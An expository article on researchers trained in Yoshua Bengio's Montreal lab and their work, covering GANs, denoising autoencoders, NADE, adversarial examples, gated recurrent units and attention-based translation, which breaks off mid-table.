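# Researchers trained in Yoshua Bengio's Montreal lab: what Goodfellow, Cho, Larochelle, Dauphin and others built and where they went

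## The Montreal lab and how it trained researchers

Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is a machine learning research institute in Montreal. It grew out of LISA, a laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded at the Université de Montréal in 1993. Bengio later received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and several people who trained in the lab also became prominent. Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce realistic images. Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, working with Bengio, developed attention, a mechanism at the core of today's language models. Hugo Larochelle helped popularise neural models that generate data one element at a time, and Yann Dauphin introduced gated linear units, a component of many language models. "Alumni" here means anyone who trained in LISA or Mila as a student, intern or postdoctoral researcher.

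### Neural networks, training and generative models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

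Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random values and improves them with the help of a cost, a number that is high when the network's outputs are poor. The gradient of the cost shows how fast the cost rises or falls as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

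Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. The only training example is x = 2, y = 6, and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is 16. The gradient of that error with respect to w is −16, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. The same arithmetic applies in a network with millions of weights, where backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers, starting from the error.

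*Deep learning of representations and its application to computer vision*, Goodfellow's 2014 doctoral thesis from the lab, explained two refinements that matter in practice. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is inefficient, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples while the accuracy of the estimate grows only with its square root. Practitioners therefore use a small random sample at each step, typically between 1 and 128 examples. They also stop training early, because a network that trains for too long memorises accidental patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. They track its performance on held-out examples and keep the best weights found.

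Many neural networks are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and output a label. A generative model instead learns the probability distribution of its training data and can produce new samples from it. A good generative model trained on many photographs of faces assigns high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like faces and very little to random static, and a sample from it is a new face. The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the training set most probable. This is often very hard for images because the probabilities of all possible images must add up to one. For Boltzmann machines, a family of generative models that LISA worked on for years, nobody can exactly compute the total needed to normalize the probabilities, except in trivial cases.

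### From LISA to Mila

Mila dates its founding to 1993, but its name and legal form are much newer. According to a 2018 Mila notice on how to spell its name, the lab began as the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs (LISA), was "briefly" the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA, in capitals), and incorporated in 2017 as Mila. Lab members still wrote "LISA" in August 2013, but by July 2015 the Centre de recherches mathématiques, in *MILA* (2015), was welcoming "MILA", headed by Bengio, as one of its own laboratories.

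In 2017, Mila grew from one professor's group at one university into a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, with Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners. It became a non-profit organisation in 2018 and opened new premises in the city's Mile-Ex district in 2019. Cho remembers 35 to 40 people in the lab in 2013, counting everyone. The community now numbers close to 2,000, according to Mila's staff profile of Hugo Larochelle.

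The phrase "Mila alumni" is therefore partly retrospective. When Mila interviewed Goodfellow for its series *Spotlight on our Alumni* and asked about "your time at Mila", he replied that "this was before Mila existed" and that the right description was a student of the Université de Montréal and LISA. Most of the others, including Larochelle, Cho and Dauphin, had also finished their training in Montreal before the 2017 incorporation.

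### Who held what position

Goodfellow did his doctorate under Bengio, with Aaron Courville, another deep learning researcher at the university, as co-adviser. His thesis is dated April 2014.

Larochelle belongs to an earlier cohort. He earned his doctorate under Bengio, then did postdoctoral research at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning. When Mila named Larochelle its scientific director, Bengio said the two had worked together for more than 20 years (Mila, 2025).

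Dauphin was also Bengio's doctoral student. The thesis, *Advances in scaling deep learning algorithms* (2016), is dated June 2015, and Dauphin received the degree in March 2016. Google Research's *Yann N. Dauphin* also gives the year as 2016.

Cho, by contrast, was already a trained machine learning researcher when he arrived in August 2013, which qualifies any claim that the lab "produced" him. He earned both his master's degree and his doctorate at Aalto University in Finland. He was a postdoctoral fellow under Bengio until summer 2015, according to the biography on SuperDataScience's podcast page *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. In Montreal he began working on language, on which he had done no research in Finland.

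According to Cho, Bahdanau first came to the lab as an intern and was still one when he proposed the idea of attention. He stayed for a doctorate under Bengio, which Mila's *Portrait of Dzmitry Bahdanau* places at both Mila and the Université de Montréal. Of the five, he best fits the description "trained at Mila".

### How the lab worked

Bengio suggested research directions but gave people a good deal of freedom. Cho told SuperDataScience in 2026 that Bengio stopped at his desk in the lab's open office one day and offered him four topics. They were Boltzmann machines, which Cho had already studied in Finland; generative stochastic networks, which seemed to him much the same; machine translation; and a fourth he no longer remembers. Cho chose translation, although he knew nothing about it and believed that nobody else in the lab did either. Bengio then sent him the visiting interns one after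 another, including Bahdanau. This is one person's memory after more than a decade, but it fits what Goodfellow wrote in 2014, when he thanked Bengio for running a lab where researchers were "so free to explore creative ideas".

Goodfellow has since linked that freedom to the state of the field. Deep learning "didn't really work yet", he told Mila, so the group kept trying very different philosophies, with less of a sense that the work had consequences. That describes the beginning of his doctorate better than its end, since by April 2014 deep learning worked rather well, at least for recognition. The first two of the four articles in his thesis concern generative models, including Boltzmann machines. While he was working on it, Hinton's group introduced dropout, which reduces memorisation by switching off randomly chosen units during training. Researchers could now train deep classifiers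 directly on labelled data. Goodfellow's third article presents maxout, a type of unit designed to work with dropout. The fourth describes a system that Google had already used to read nearly 100 million house numbers from street photographs.

The lab wrote its own software for trying many ideas quickly. Its foundation was Theano, in development since 2008. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) described how it works in *Theano*. A researcher writes a formula in Python, a programming language that is convenient but slow at arithmetic. Before evaluating the formula, Theano stores it as a graph of variables and operations, simplifies the graph, and compiles it into fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. Theano can also derive the formula's gradient automatically by working backwards through the graph. Researchers can therefore change a network's design without redoing the calculus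 by hand, which used to be tedious and a common source of mistakes. A special operation for loops extends this to sequences of unknown length, which recurrent networks need because they read a sentence one word at a time.

Pylearn2 was built on Theano and was LISA's third attempt at a research library (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, *Pylearn2*, 2013). Committees of lab members met in late 2010, concluded that no public library suited their kind of research, and drafted a design. The first code came out of a class project in early 2011. The library kept the data, the model and the training procedure separate, so that a researcher could replace one and keep the others. It also accepted training methods whose objective function nobody can calculate, as with Boltzmann machines, provided that the researcher could supply an approximate gradient. This flexibility required users to understand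 the algorithms they were running, a drawback the developers openly accepted. Until 2013 most users were members of the lab.

Writing research software usually does little for an academic career, which depends on papers and citations. LISA therefore published papers about its software and listed the contributors as authors. Goodfellow and colleagues asked researchers who used Pylearn2 in published work to cite it, though the licence did not require this. The 2016 Theano paper lists more than a hundred authors alphabetically, including Bahdanau, Cho, Dauphin and Goodfellow. Some came from outside the lab, such as Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI, so being listed is evidence that someone contributed to Theano, but not that they trained in Montreal. Goodfellow regards LISA and Bengio as leaders in giving academic credit for open-source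 work, though he is not a neutral judge because he put a great deal of work into both Pylearn2 and Theano. The author lists confirm that the lab gave such credit, but not that it was a leader in doing so.

Theano's developers were already comparing it with Google's TensorFlow in 2016, and development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023), a survey of the field.

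### Two weeks in 2014

The writing of the GAN paper illustrates these habits. Goodfellow gives the fullest account in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, an interview with Bauman (2025). He was recalling events from eleven years earlier, and he has told the story many times.

By late May 2014 Goodfellow had handed in his thesis and was writing a textbook, mostly away from the lab. He had no plans to submit anything to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference with a deadline about two weeks away. The lab held a going-away party at a bar for him and for Razvan Pascanu, who was leaving for the AI company DeepMind. There, some fellow students asked Goodfellow for programming advice on training a network to generate photographs. They wanted to check its output against statistics of real photographs, starting with the average brightness, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then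 the product of every triplet. Goodfellow objected that the triplets wouldn't fit in a graphics chip's memory. An image of only a thousand pixels has about 166 million of them. He proposed that a second network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand in all. The others replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop.

Goodfellow went home and tried the idea. By his account it took about an hour, because he already had the code for a classifier from an earlier paper. He reused it for the network that judges images, reversed a copy to make the network that generates them, and wrote a small new piece to pass the learning signal from one to the other. The first run produced recognisable handwritten digits within minutes. He calls this luck, because researchers usually have to try dozens of settings before a new design works. The next day he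 wrote to the lab to ask who wanted to write a paper.

The paper had eight authors, including Bengio, Courville and two visiting students, Jean Pouget-Abadie from the École Polytechnique in France and Sherjil Ozair from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. They divided up the work of testing the method on several datasets and proving that, under ideal conditions, it recovers the true distribution of the data. Partway through, they found they needed a feature that Theano did not yet have. Frédéric Bastien, a lab employee who maintained Theano, was already working on it and finished it in time.

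No document from 2014 can confirm the argument at the bar or the single hour of coding, but there is better evidence for the collaboration. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) thanks Bastien, "who rushed a Theano feature specifically to benefit this project", Dauphin for code used to evaluate the results, and Cho for helpful discussions. It also thanks Les Trois Brasseurs, a brewpub. The judging network in the paper uses maxout and dropout, which fits the story of the recycled classifier.

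Goodfellow stresses that everyone involved in the GAN paper had already worked on generative models for years, so the speed of the work can be misleading. They had mostly seen such models as preparation for another task. A network would first learn to model images, which made it easier to then learn to label them. By 2014 labelling no longer needed that first step. The lab had expertise and code whose original purpose had largely disappeared, and the GAN paper put them to another use.

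### The textbook

*Deep Learning*, the textbook Goodfellow had been writing, came out in 2016 with him as lead author and Bengio and Courville as co-authors. In his thesis he had described the project as helping Bengio write a textbook, and a Google fellowship gave him time for it.

The book starts with linear algebra, probability and the basics of machine learning. It then covers the networks in practical use at the time, including convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences, and ends with research topics, the last of which is deep generative models. Goodfellow told Bauman that they had put prerequisites first and the material most likely to go out of date last, and had not meant to present generative models as the summit of the field, as some readers thought. He conceded some bias, because all three authors were experts in generative models and wrote about what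 they knew.

The book's largest gap, which is noted in its introduction, is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The three authors left it out for the same reason. Goodfellow said none of them knew the subject well enough to write a good chapter on it. In 2016 many people saw the omission as a defect, because DeepMind's AlphaGo had just used the method to beat one of the world's best Go players.

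## Generating data and fooling classifiers: the work of Larochelle and Goodfellow

Larochelle's best-known early work in the Montreal lab, the denoising autoencoder, was meant to prepare neural networks for classification. His later work and Goodfellow's moved towards generating data for its own sake.

### Repairing damaged inputs

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If the code is large enough, the network can copy the input and learn nothing useful. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) prevented this by damaging the input before encoding it.

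A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit consists of 784 numbers, one per pixel. The procedure sets a fixed share of them, chosen at random, to zero. If the share is 25%, it erases 196 pixels. The network encodes the damaged image and reconstructs a full image from the code, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the clean original. To fill in the erased pixels, the network must learn how pixels depend on one another, for instance that a gap in the middle of a pen stroke probably contains ink.

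To give deep networks a good starting point, the researchers trained one layer as a denoising autoencoder, used its output to train the next, and then adjusted the whole stack on labelled examples. Their contribution was using denoising to learn features. They traced the idea of denoising with autoencoders to 1987 work by Yann LeCun and by Patrick Gallinari and colleagues.

They also explained the method geometrically. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and damaging an image usually moves it out of that part. The network therefore learns to move improbable points back towards probable ones, with larger steps from farther away. Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, rely on the same kind of movement.

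### Predicting one element at a time

The neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE) computes the exact probability of an image without the normalising constant that makes Boltzmann machines hard to use. Larochelle and Iain Murray published the first version in 2011, after Larochelle had left Bengio's lab. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (2016), by Uria, Côté and colleagues including Murray and Larochelle, gives the fullest account.

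NADE starts from a rule that holds for any probability distribution:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_d | x_<d)

Here x_d is the d-th element and x_<d is all the elements before it. Suppose an image has three pixels, each either 1 (ink) or 0 (blank). If the model gives the first pixel a 0.6 chance of ink, the second a 0.5 chance of being blank given the first, and the third a 0.9 chance of ink given both, then the image 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The two probabilities at each pixel add up to one, so the probabilities of all eight possible images do too.

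A small network makes each prediction:

h_d = sigm(W_<d x_<d + c)

p(x_d = 1 | x_<d) = sigm(V_d h_d + b_d)

The function sigm maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The hidden values h_d summarise the pixels so far, and the second line turns the summary into a probability. W, V, b and c are learned.

All the predictions share the matrix W. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden values, separate networks would need about 153 million weights to read their inputs, while the shared matrix has about 390,000. Sharing also saves time because, for each new pixel, the model adds that pixel's contribution to the previous sum instead of starting again. The design came from Boltzmann machines. Uria and colleagues showed that NADE's calculation matches a single pass of a standard approximation used in a restricted Boltzmann machine.

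Most current language models use the same factorisation, with words or pieces of words in place of pixels. A language model predicts each piece from the earlier ones, and training raises the probability of the piece that came next, as NADE's training does for pixels. NADE handles a fixed number of elements and has separate weights for each position, whereas a language model must handle texts of any length. Text also has a natural order, while the order of pixels is arbitrary.

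Uria and colleagues credited NADE's approach to earlier work by Brendan Frey and colleagues, who used a simple linear model for each prediction in 1996, and by Yoshua and Samy Bengio, who used a neural network for each in 2000. NADE made the neural version much smaller. A later variant trains one deep network on random orderings, so it can predict any missing element from any subset of the others. *Enhancing Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimators for Image Reconstruction* (2025) extends the method and applies it to rebuilding images.

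The factorisation makes sampling slow because each element can be generated only after the ones before it. A GAN produces a whole image in one pass but doesn't provide an explicit probability. In a talk, Goodfellow (2016) placed NADE on the "explicit density" branch of a family tree of generative models and GANs on the "implicit density" branch.

### Two networks in competition

A GAN has a generator, G, and a discriminator, D. The generator takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into an image, G(z). The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Both pursue one objective, in opposite directions:

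min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The discriminator raises the total by assigning values near 1 to real images and near 0 to generated ones. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In the 2014 experiments, one step of gradient ascent on the discriminator's weights came before each step of descent on the generator's. The generator never receives real images and learns only from the gradient backpropagated through the discriminator. This gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the generated image look more real.

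For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability of x in the data and p_g(x) its probability under the generator. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, A and B. The data contain 75% A and 25% B, while the generator produces 25% A and 75% B. The best discriminator outputs 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With natural logarithms, the objective is then about −1.12. Since A gets the higher rating, the generator gains by making more of it. Once it also produces 75% A, the best discriminator answers 1/2 for both kinds and the objective falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against a best-responding discriminator, and that it reaches it only when its distribution equals that of the data.

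The proofs assume that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Real training adjusts the network's weights, and Goodfellow and his co-authors acknowledged that the proofs do not apply there. In comments published by NIPS, one reviewer objected that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". The experiments were also modest. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 on an estimate of how well it fitted unseen images, against 214 for the best older model in the comparison, but on faces it came second. The estimate was unreliable, and the researchers did not claim that the GAN's samples were better than those of existing methods.

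### Why training is unstable

Gradient descent on a single cost reduces that cost, but in a game each player's step also changes the other's objective. For example, if one player picks x to make the product xy small and another picks y to make it large, the solution is x = y = 0. If both start at 1 and take a simultaneous gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, x becomes 0.9 and y becomes 1.1. The players circle the solution, and their squared distance from it grows by 1% with every step, from 2 to 2.02 after the first.

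A discriminator that is too good causes a different problem. Early in training it easily rejects generated images, and the term the generator minimises, log(1 − D(G(z))), becomes nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. When the discriminator rates an image at 0.01, the new term changes about 100 times as fast with the rating as the old one. This "non-saturating" loss became standard, but *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proved that as the discriminator approaches the ideal, the original loss leads to vanishing gradients and the alternative to very unstable updates. Because a weak discriminator also gives inaccurate guidance, users had to guess how much to train it.

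The generator may also produce only a few kinds of convincing image and ignore the rest of the data, a failure now known as mode collapse. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned of it in the 2014 paper, where they called it "the Helvetica scenario".

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that a better loss removes much of this trouble. Their version rates each generated image relative to a real one, so the generator gains little by pushing all its images just past a single boundary. It also penalises the discriminator for reacting too steeply to small changes in real or generated images. They tested the relative loss and the penalties on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With the penalty on real images alone, training broke down. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the kinds under the classic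 loss and all 1,000 under the relative loss. This is good evidence that the 2014 loss, rather than adversarial training itself, caused some of the instability, although their proof of convergence covers only networks already close to the solution.

### What replaced GANs, and where they survive

GANs led image generation for several years before diffusion models overtook them. To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to real images and have a network recover the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. A denoising autoencoder has the same task, but a diffusion model is trained on many levels of noise, from slight to total, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in repeated steps. The 2008 paper described a way to draw samples, but that method started with a damaged training example and repaired it once. Other groups developed diffusion models, so the denoising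 autoencoder is better described as a forerunner.

A diffusion model learns by minimising an ordinary prediction error, without an opposing network. Goodfellow explained the shift away from GANs similarly, telling Bauman that the methods that replaced them avoided the "layer of complexity" of a second network inside the training loop.

Researchers usually compare image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better. *Neon* (2025) lists results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

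| Model | Type | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| IMM | few-step model | 1 | 7.77 |
| REPA-UCGM | diffusion | 80 | 1.06 |
| xAR-L | autoregressive | 50 | 1.28 |

The best scores thus come from slower models, including one from NADE's autoregressive family. When each model runs its network only once, the GAN scores far better than IMM. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) lowered the one-run score to 2.18. Huang and colleagues blamed part of the remaining gap on neglect, since popular GANs still used network designs similar to those of 2015.

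Adversarial losses are still in use mainly because they make generation faster. Developers train a diffusion model, then add a discriminator to teach it to generate output in one step. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* to generate two-second videos at 1280 × 720 pixels in real time. *SeedVR2* (2025) adapts the technique to restoring poor-quality video. The discriminator in that line of work starts as a copy of the diffusion network, and its loss combines the non-saturating loss of 2014 with a stabilising penalty. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several more such systems, including one that streams video frame by frame.

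Other uses are narrower. *AdvFD* (2026) adds an adversarial signal when refining trained image generators. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses Huang and colleagues' GAN to create embryo images where real ones are scarce.

GANs do not extend directly to text, because the generator learns from tiny changes to its output and a word cannot change by a tiny amount. When a NIPS reviewer suggested generating sentences, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that this would need an extension to discrete data. Language modelling instead developed through autoregressive models.

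### Schmidhuber's priority claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, argues that GANs are a special case of his earlier work. Schmidhuber (2019) makes two separate comparisons in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*.

The first is with "artificial curiosity", which he published in 1990. One network chooses actions and a second predicts their effects. The first network earns a reward when the second is wrong, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the second cannot yet predict. The action could be to output an image, with the environment returning 1 if the image belongs to a given collection and 0 if not. If a real image from the collection replaces the output in a fixed share of cases, the predictor acts as a discriminator and the first network as a generator.

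The second comparison is with predictability minimization, a method from 1991. One network encodes data as a set of numbers, and another predicts each number from the rest. The encoder learns to make those predictions less accurate, which pushes the numbers towards being statistically independent.

The dispute over predictability minimization began before the GAN paper appeared. In 2014 an anonymous NIPS reviewer asked whether the new method reversed the older one and should "perhaps be called 'inverse PM'". Goodfellow and colleagues answered that a GAN is a minimax game on one value function, whereas each network in predictability minimization has its own objective. In the published paper, they repeated that only GANs are a minimax game and added two other differences. Competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, but in the older method it is added to some other task. The older networks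 also compete over single numbers, while a GAN's generator passes a whole image to its opponent.

Schmidhuber rejected the first and third points. He quoted his group's papers of 1996 and 1999, in which the encoder maximises essentially the same function that the predictor minimises, and said there was no other task. His argument is the stronger one on this point. But he conceded that, as far as he knew, no paper on predictability minimization had explicitly mentioned using it to generate data, which is the purpose of a GAN.

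The 2014 reply does not address artificial curiosity, where the resemblance is closer. Even so, Schmidhuber has to specify an environment that turns the 1990 system into an image generator. The labels also differ slightly. His depend on whether an image is in the collection, while a GAN's depend on where the image came from, so a perfect generated copy still counts as fake, which is why the discriminator ends at 1/2. Schmidhuber therefore deserves credit for the general idea of two networks with opposed objectives, and the Montreal group deserves credit for the working method for generating realistic data.

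### Small changes that fool classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Despite the similar name, it does not involve training a generator, as a generative adversarial network does.

Two groups reported the effect in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) first presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that year. Motivated by security, they used gradients to find inputs that evade a classifier. In one demonstration, summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a digit that people plainly see as a 3 was classified as a 7 by a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely visible changes could make deep networks misclassify photographs. The same change often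 fooled a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, still in Montreal, was a co-author, though most of the team worked at Google or New York University.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), written after Goodfellow had moved to Google, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Many researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and someone may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, this changes the sum by ε × m × n.

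Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier when many of them push a weighted sum of its inputs in the same direction. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 10.5, which is easily enough to change a label. With 100 inputs, it would rise by only 0.007. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the full image's sum by about 0.03.

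Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. This suggested a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the weights, whereas the attack computes how it changes with the input. The attack keeps only the plus or minus sign for each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one backpropagation pass, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues required solving a computationally intensive optimisation problem for each image.

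A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when ε was 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation, though it does not exclude other causes.

Adversarial training includes such examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on its altered version, and made new altered versions as the network changed. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%.

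Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples, and the 2014 paper's advance was to reduce the computation enough for routine use. The protection was partial. When the improved network misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the one-step attack used in training, so it is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who takes many smaller steps.

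Later researchers trained models against such stronger attacks, and others developed certified defences, which guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter the label. Defence was still an active research problem in 2025. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) cites both approaches but aims only to detect that an input has been tampered with.

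## Attention and gates in language models: the work of Cho, Bahdanau and Dauphin

When Cho chose machine translation from Bengio's list of topics in 2013, most translation systems were phrase-based. A phrase-based system stores a large table of short phrases with their possible translations and searches for the combination that makes the most probable sentence. Engineers build and tune its parts separately. Cho, Bahdanau and others in the Montreal group first added a neural network to such a system and, within months, tried to replace the whole system with a neural network.

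### The encoder-decoder and its gates

In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues joined two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, reads the source phrase one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. Its state after the last word is a summary, c, of the whole phrase. The second, the decoder, predicts each word of the translation from c and the words already produced. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct translations more probable. Source and translation can differ in length and word order.

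Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results with ordinary recurrent units, which recompute the whole state at every word. They designed a new one, which researchers now call the gated recurrent unit:

r_t = sigm(W_r x_t + U_r h_t−1)

z_t = sigm(W_z x_t + U_z h_t−1)

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_t−1))

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_t−1 + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Here x_t is the current word, written as a list of numbers, and h_t−1 is the previous state. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The W and U matrices are learned.

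The reset gate, r, controls how much of the old state enters h̃, the candidate for the new state. When r is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current word. The update gate, z, controls how much of the old state is kept. Suppose one number in the state is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.2. If z is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.70, so the unit keeps most of its old value. If z is 0.1, the new value is −0.10.

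Every number in the state has its own gates, so some can hold information for a long time while others change with each word. An update gate that stays at 0.99 for 30 words preserves 74% of the original value, but one that stays at 0.5 preserves less than a billionth. The gradient travels back along the same path and shrinks by the same factors, so open gates also help the network learn from distant words. (Bahdanau's later paper on attention swaps the roles of z and 1 − z.)

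Gating came from the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. The Montreal unit is simpler, with two gates and no separate memory cell.

Cho and colleagues used their network to score the entries in the phrase table of Moses, an open-source phrase-based translation system. They measured translation quality from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts the words and short runs of words a translation shares with a human one and penalises translations that are too short. Adding the network's scores raised Moses's BLEU score on English-French translation from 33.30 to 33.87, and adding a neural language model as well raised it to 34.64.

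### One summary for the whole sentence

The summary c has the same size however long the sentence is, and in the Montreal experiments it held 1,000 numbers. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) measured the consequences by having the network translate whole sentences without Moses. The network scored 13.92, against 33.30 for Moses. On sentences of 10 to 20 words the gap was smaller, at 20.99 against 32.00.

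The network could fail badly on long sentences. One English sentence was about how a state could guarantee access to licensed marijuana while banning cannabis businesses within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. The network translated it into a French sentence about children's rights within a blood-collection company.

Besides struggling with long sentences, the network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words it scored 23.45, against 35.63 for Moses. Cho and colleagues thought the fixed-length summary was the most obvious explanation for the trouble with long sentences, but a second type of encoder had the same weakness, so they also suspected the decoder.

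*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a similar system, developed at Google at about the same time. It used four-layer LSTM networks and summarized the source sentence in 8,000 numbers. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. The researchers believed this helped because it brings the first source words close to the first words of the translation, giving training some short-range connections to start from. Five such networks together scored 34.81. By their account, this was the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one on a large translation task.

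The system Sutskever and colleagues built at Google had little trouble with long sentences, so a fixed-length summary can handle such sentences if the network is large enough. Sutskever's group cited the Montreal encoder-decoder as the same basic approach. Both groups cited an earlier version from 2013 by Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom, so neither can claim sole credit for the encoder-decoder.

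### Attention, step by step

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed the single summary. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, h_j, for every source word j. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. h_j joins their states at that word, so it describes the word and its context on both sides.

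Before producing output word i, the decoder has a state, s_i−1, that reflects what it has written so far. A small network compares this state with each source word and gives a score:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_i−1 + U h_j)

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The decoder then receives the weighted sum of the source words' lists, which replaces the fixed summary:

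c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Suppose a sentence has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' lists are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.33), which is closest to the first word's list. The decoder's state changes for the next output word, so the scores and weights change too.

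The network learns which source words match which translated words without labeled examples of those matches. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model. Fractional weights also let the decoder use several source words at once. To translate "the man" into French, the decoder must choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the right choice depends on the noun. The trained model gave weight to both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'".

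Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting, but its focus could only move forwards. This is a serious limitation in translation, where word order often changes. When the Montreal model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the most weight first on "Area", then on "Economic", then on "European".

### The translation results

Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same 348 million words of parallel English and French text. They trained each type once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. Each model trained for about five days, and they let one attention model train for longer. The test set had 3,003 sentences from news articles. The last column covers only sentences without unknown words.

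| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
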